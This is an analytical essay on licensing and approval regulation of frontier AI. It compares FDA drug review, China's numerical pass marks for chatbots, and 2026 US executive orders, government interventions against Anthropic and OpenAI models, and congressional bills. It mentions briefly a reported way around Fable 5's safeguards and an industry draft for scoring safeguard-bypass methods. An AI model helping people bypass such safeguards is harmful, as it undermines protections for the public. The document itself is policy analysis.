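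An ideal regulator would use three thresholds. Before release, it would abandon the product if *q* fell to *s*\* and approve it if *q* rose to *S*\*. After release, it would withdraw the product if *q* fell to *z*\*. Henry and colleagues show that *s*\* ≤ *z*\* ≤ *S*\*. If the thresholds were 20%, 40% and 90%, and *q* were 30%, the regulator would withdraw a product already on sale but keep testing one not yet released, because in the model only sales expose the public to harm.

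A simpler example with invented figures shows what early release gains and risks. Suppose that a model will be useful for 24 months. There is an 80% chance that it is good, in which case it is worth $10 million a month to society, and a 20% chance that it is bad and costs society $20 million a month. Either six months of testing or six months of use would reveal which. Ignoring the cost of the tests, testing first gives an expected benefit of

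0.8 × 10 × 18 = $144 million,

because a good model is then in use for only 18 months. Releasing it immediately and withdrawing it after six months if it is bad gives

0.8 × 10 × 24 − 0.2 × 20 × 6 = $168 million.

Early release wins here, but only because withdrawal stops the harm:

| If the model is bad | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws it after six months and the harm stops | $168 million | $144 million |
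| The weights are public, so the harm continues for all 24 months | $96 million | $144 million |
| It does an extra $1 billion of damage before the developer withdraws it | −$32 million | $144 million |

In the last row, faster withdrawal would help only if it came before the damage. Testing first would still be worth $32 million in that case, even if tests missed half of bad models and those models then did the same damage in their first six months on sale.

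The main model in Henry and colleagues' paper resembles the first row, since harm builds up steadily and withdrawal ends it at no cost. They also mention a version in which the harm comes as a single event. Once it happens, "the harm is already done", so the threat of paying for it no longer gives the firm a reason to withdraw the product. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a related problem, in which useful evidence arrives only after an activity has begun and the activity is costly to undo. For AI, publishing a model's weights or helping someone start an epidemic would be more extreme cases, because no amount of money could fully undo them.

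Henry and colleagues also ask what lawsuits add. In their model, a firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Making the firm pay for all the harm would fix this if the firm also received all the benefits. But many products, such as vaccines, also help people who don't pay for them, and a firm that pays for all the harm but receives only some of the benefits gives up on good products too early.

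The best mix therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to others. If that share is small, the regulator should use the ideal thresholds and let liability discourage firms from pursuing too many doubtful products. If it is large, the regulator should remove liability and set somewhat lower standards for both approval and withdrawal, so that firms keep developing products.

Frontier models may well bring large benefits that their developers cannot charge for, which would favour lenient approval and protection from lawsuits. But Henry and colleagues' model assumes that everyone sees the evidence as it arrives. They cite Vioxx as a case in which the company failed to report some evidence of harm after approval, and describe monitoring of drugs as "fraught with reporting issues". Where developers can hide evidence, the case for shielding them from lawsuits is weaker.

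A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a chatbot that stays on its developer's servers if the main concern is a gradual harm, such as made-up facts, that the developer has shown it can detect and correct. The regulator should want much stronger evidence before the developer publishes the same model's weights, because it would have no later chance to act on what it learned.

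## Whether a licensing authority can decide by a known standard

A regulator that can block or withdraw a frontier model can cost the model's developer a lot of money. To tell a sound decision from an arbitrary one, the developer, its rivals and the public need to know the regulator's standard and see how the regulator applied it. They also need somewhere to challenge a decision they think is wrong.

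### How a company can challenge the FDA

US law lists the grounds on which the FDA may refuse a new drug, such as inadequate safety tests or a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. The agency also publishes guidance on the evidence it expects for particular diseases. After a 60-day initial check, it aims to decide on 90% of applications for wholly new drugs within ten months, or six months for drugs that could be a major improvement.

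The FDA sometimes consults outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. If the agency turns a drug down, its letter must describe the specific deficiencies. The company can then supply what is missing, appeal to more senior officials, or ask for a formal hearing and eventually go to a federal appeals court.

These procedures create a record that outsiders can check, though they do not give the FDA a numerical pass mark. In 2011 FDA scientists concluded that girls of any age could safely buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled them. In 2013 a federal judge compared her decision with the agency's usual treatment of such drugs and called it "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The FDA lifted the age limit soon afterwards. Without the scientists'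 written reasons and a history of similar decisions, the judge would have had little to compare Sebelius's decision with.

In practice the FDA often falls short of this ideal. It does not have to follow its advisers, and Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that it disagreed with 22% of 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015, usually because it wanted to be stricter. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted that a trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was not primary evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. Seven months later the agency approved the drug on a basis it had not asked the committee to consider, and three advisers resigned.

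For decades the FDA also kept most of its refusal letters confidential. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases and found that the releases disclosed only 14% of the statements in the letters. The FDA began publishing these letters in bulk in 2025.

Appeals can take years. Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied in 2018 to sell its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag, and the FDA turned it down in 2019. In August 2025 an appeals court ruled that the agency had wrongly denied the company a hearing. If an AI developer had to wait six years to win a hearing, its model would be obsolete by then.

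### China's published pass marks

China has numerical standards for generative AI. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. This covers most public chatbots, but not tools used only within a company. An app built on another company's filed model can usually go through a simpler local registration.

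This process is in substance approval regulation, because officials can test a service themselves and withhold registration, though the government calls it filing rather than licensing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported that 346 services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Companies are formally free not to follow it, but officials use it to judge filings. It sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

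| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

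The company draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 risks. These include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, discrimination, infringing people's privacy and, for services such as medical advice, inaccuracy. Under the last row of the table, a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive.

This is acceptance sampling, and a sample of 1,000 separates good services from bad ones quite sharply. If the results for each question are independent, a service that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing. The chance falls to about half at 90% and about 3% at 88%.

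The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so users can still learn little from the pass mark about how often the service fails in ordinary conversation, or against people who know how to get round safeguards. The company can write its own question bank, and an easy one would make any pass mark easy to reach. Officials limit this problem by running their own tests, but outsiders cannot see how much those tests help.

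The standard also misses the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing in the US. Its list of 31 risks includes no test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and none of the risks covers what an agent does with its tools. A 2024 version of the requirements told companies to watch for such dangers but set no test for them.

China's numerical pass marks are public, but the judgements behind them are much less so. Whether an answer about Chinese politics is acceptable depends on what officials consider subversive or damaging to the national image. The 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision, and a company has little chance in practice of overturning a refusal on political grounds. China's pass marks are therefore clearer than the FDA's, but its decisions are harder to contest.

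### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

The US government spent much of 2026 deciding whether to review models at all. On 6 May, while explaining that officials were studying a possible order to vet risky new models, Kevin Hassett spoke of models being proven safe "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026), though the FDA does not require such proof.

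The order that officials drafted was far milder. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version in which developers could volunteer to give the government early access to their models for up to 90 days. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary system could become a licensing system.

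Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The revision cut the government's access to at most 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The agencies had 60 days to design this framework.

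That part of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use it as the legal basis for a licence. It does not ban licensing, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

The order also does not state what result would make a covered model fit or unfit for release. The benchmark determines only which models the government would like to examine, and the order does not mention weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps: a developer can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find some dangers, and it is unclear who will pay for parts of the work.

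### Two interventions before the rules existed

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and confirmed that it had come from the Commerce Department, which administers many export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

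According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of this. It argued that the weakness was minor and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's because the government had not published one.

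Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global (2026)).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a stronger filter, which also blocks more harmless requests, and the company's promises to give the government earlier access to future models. DW reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to commitments from the company. These look much like licence conditions, but the two sides negotiated them in private.

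US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI said the model had not crossed the most serious cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. It said it was staggering the release at the government's request because no official framework existed yet (Fortune, 2026).

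The government's testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given a green light. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). That may be legally true, but a company that had just watched a competitor lose its two best models for almost three weeks had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

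### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House met its August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The order made only the benchmark and the threshold secret, so many observers had expected to see the rest. An official told Axios that the other parts being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers (Fortune, 2026).

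*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes part of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials take part in a review, so no single office is responsible. Developers must keep the models in secure environments for a 30-day period and log who uses them during that time.

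The framework exempts open models, meaning those with public weights. This is odd on safety grounds, because a government cannot recall an open model after release the way it recalled Fable 5. The exemption makes more sense as a way to avoid restricting research and small companies, and the most capable models are currently closed. It would become much harder to defend if an open model matched their capabilities.

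### Whether this is licensing without due process

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House's approach "a licensing system in disguise". Cato dislikes the FDA's approach and would not want it for AI, but argues that the FDA at least has an established process that ties decisions to specific risks, and powers defined by Congress. Under the White House's approach, companies don't know what makes a model too dangerous, which powers officials might use, or how to contest a decision. Cato expects this to invite favouritism and retaliation.

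Existing law supports Cato's point about appeals. The 2018 law behind most US export controls exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it could not ask a court whether the Commerce Department's reasons were adequate, as a drug company can with the FDA's.

Cato's claim that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests is weaker, because Anthropic had not refused. It had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and still lost access to its model. The episode is better evidence that cooperating did not protect a developer. A licence would normally offer some protection, because a regulator that had approved a product would have to explain what had changed.

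The informal approach was at least quick. OpenAI launched publicly two weeks after news of the government's request, while the FDA's fastest ordinary target is six months. A government also can't hold a long hearing before it stops a model that is helping people attack hospitals. Under drug law, the health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard", but must promptly notify the company and offer it a fast hearing. Only the secretary can use this power, and its one well-known use was in 1977, against a diabetes drug called phenformin. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power, so that it could act urgently and still explain its decision.

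### Whether one agency should set and apply the standard

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outsider could notice a technical flaw in the benchmark. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evidence. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

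Separating the job of writing the standard from the job of applying it would help, but the FDA also does both with its own guidance. The FDA is limited because companies can read the guidance, advisers can criticise the agency in public, and courts can overrule it. Liu's assessors would also be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department would designate them and the NSA is part of that department.

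There is good reason to keep some of the benchmark secret, because publishing the test problems could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on those particular problems. But the NSA could still explain publicly what kinds of attack it tests, what level of ability concerns it, and what a developer could do to reduce the concern. Outside experts with security clearances could check the secret part.

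Officials would also need a standard for judging weaknesses found after release. Anthropic concedes that the industry has none, so governments have no agreed basis for deciding when to act. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily people could learn of it.

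The first of these resembles the FDA's comparison of a new drug with existing treatments, and it is sensible for a single decision. But small increases in danger could add up over time, as small losses can when a device maker compares each update only with the previous one. A regulator would also need a fixed limit, and would be unwise to let the companies choose it.

### A settled process or a panicked one

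Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote after Trump cancelled the May ceremony and before the June signing. They accepted that the draft's 90-day review would delay developers that took part, that CAISI might not have enough staff, and that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to pick winners. They still thought the order was worthwhile despite these problems. Without a settled process, they argued, the government would improvise rules under political pressure after the first serious incident, and those rules would be "indiscriminate and panicked".

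The directive to Anthropic came 17 days later and fits the prediction fairly well. Officials used a broad tool, gave no specific reasons and affected far more people than they had named. But the case is limited as a test of the argument because, although Trump had signed the order by then, agencies had not yet designed the framework. Nobody can tell whether officials would have used it had it been ready. Because the framework is voluntary, they could also ignore it and use export controls again.

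Sacks was also right that a voluntary system would begin to work like licensing, which happened within weeks, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. His remedy of having no order at all would not have prevented this, because neither intervention relied on powers that the order created. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded from its own experience that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

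### What Congress has proposed

Senate negotiators discussed such a law in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises Reuters' reporting on the draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of its commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

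Another version under discussion would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).

A power to block a release is weaker than a requirement to get permission. It resembles the 1938 drug law, under which a company could start selling unless the FDA objected in time. The government would have to find the problem, and its chance of doing so would depend largely on how early it saw the model and whether developers had to hand over their test results.

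Other senators and House members had their own plans. The table shows the main ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models |
| AI evaluation bill | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI |
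| FRONTIER Act, in the House | Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Require registration, annual audits, transparency reports and incident reports |
| House "kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a way for a person to shut a system down |

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would require testing of the largest models and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part. As Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes them, the FRONTIER Act's audits and reports resemble the state laws in New York, California and Illinois, so the act is closer to process regulation than to a drug-style licence.

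None of these had become law by early December 2026. Solender reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had ruled out action before the November elections, and that Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Republican senator with his own kill-switch bill, said a broader law would be "impossible" before the elections and probably until the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By the end of September, the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

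Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control which bills get a vote. The newsletter Transformer judged that month that a strong law on AI had become much more likely, but a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

If Congress revives the Senate draft, the right to go to court will be worth little unless the law also gives judges specific standards to apply. A judge could check whether the government had followed published criteria, tested the right version of the model and answered the developer's evidence. If the only question were whether a model was "unsafe", most judges would probably defer to the officials who had seen the classified results. The law would also need to set a deadline for the court, because a developer that waits a year for a ruling has lost most of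 the benefit of winning.
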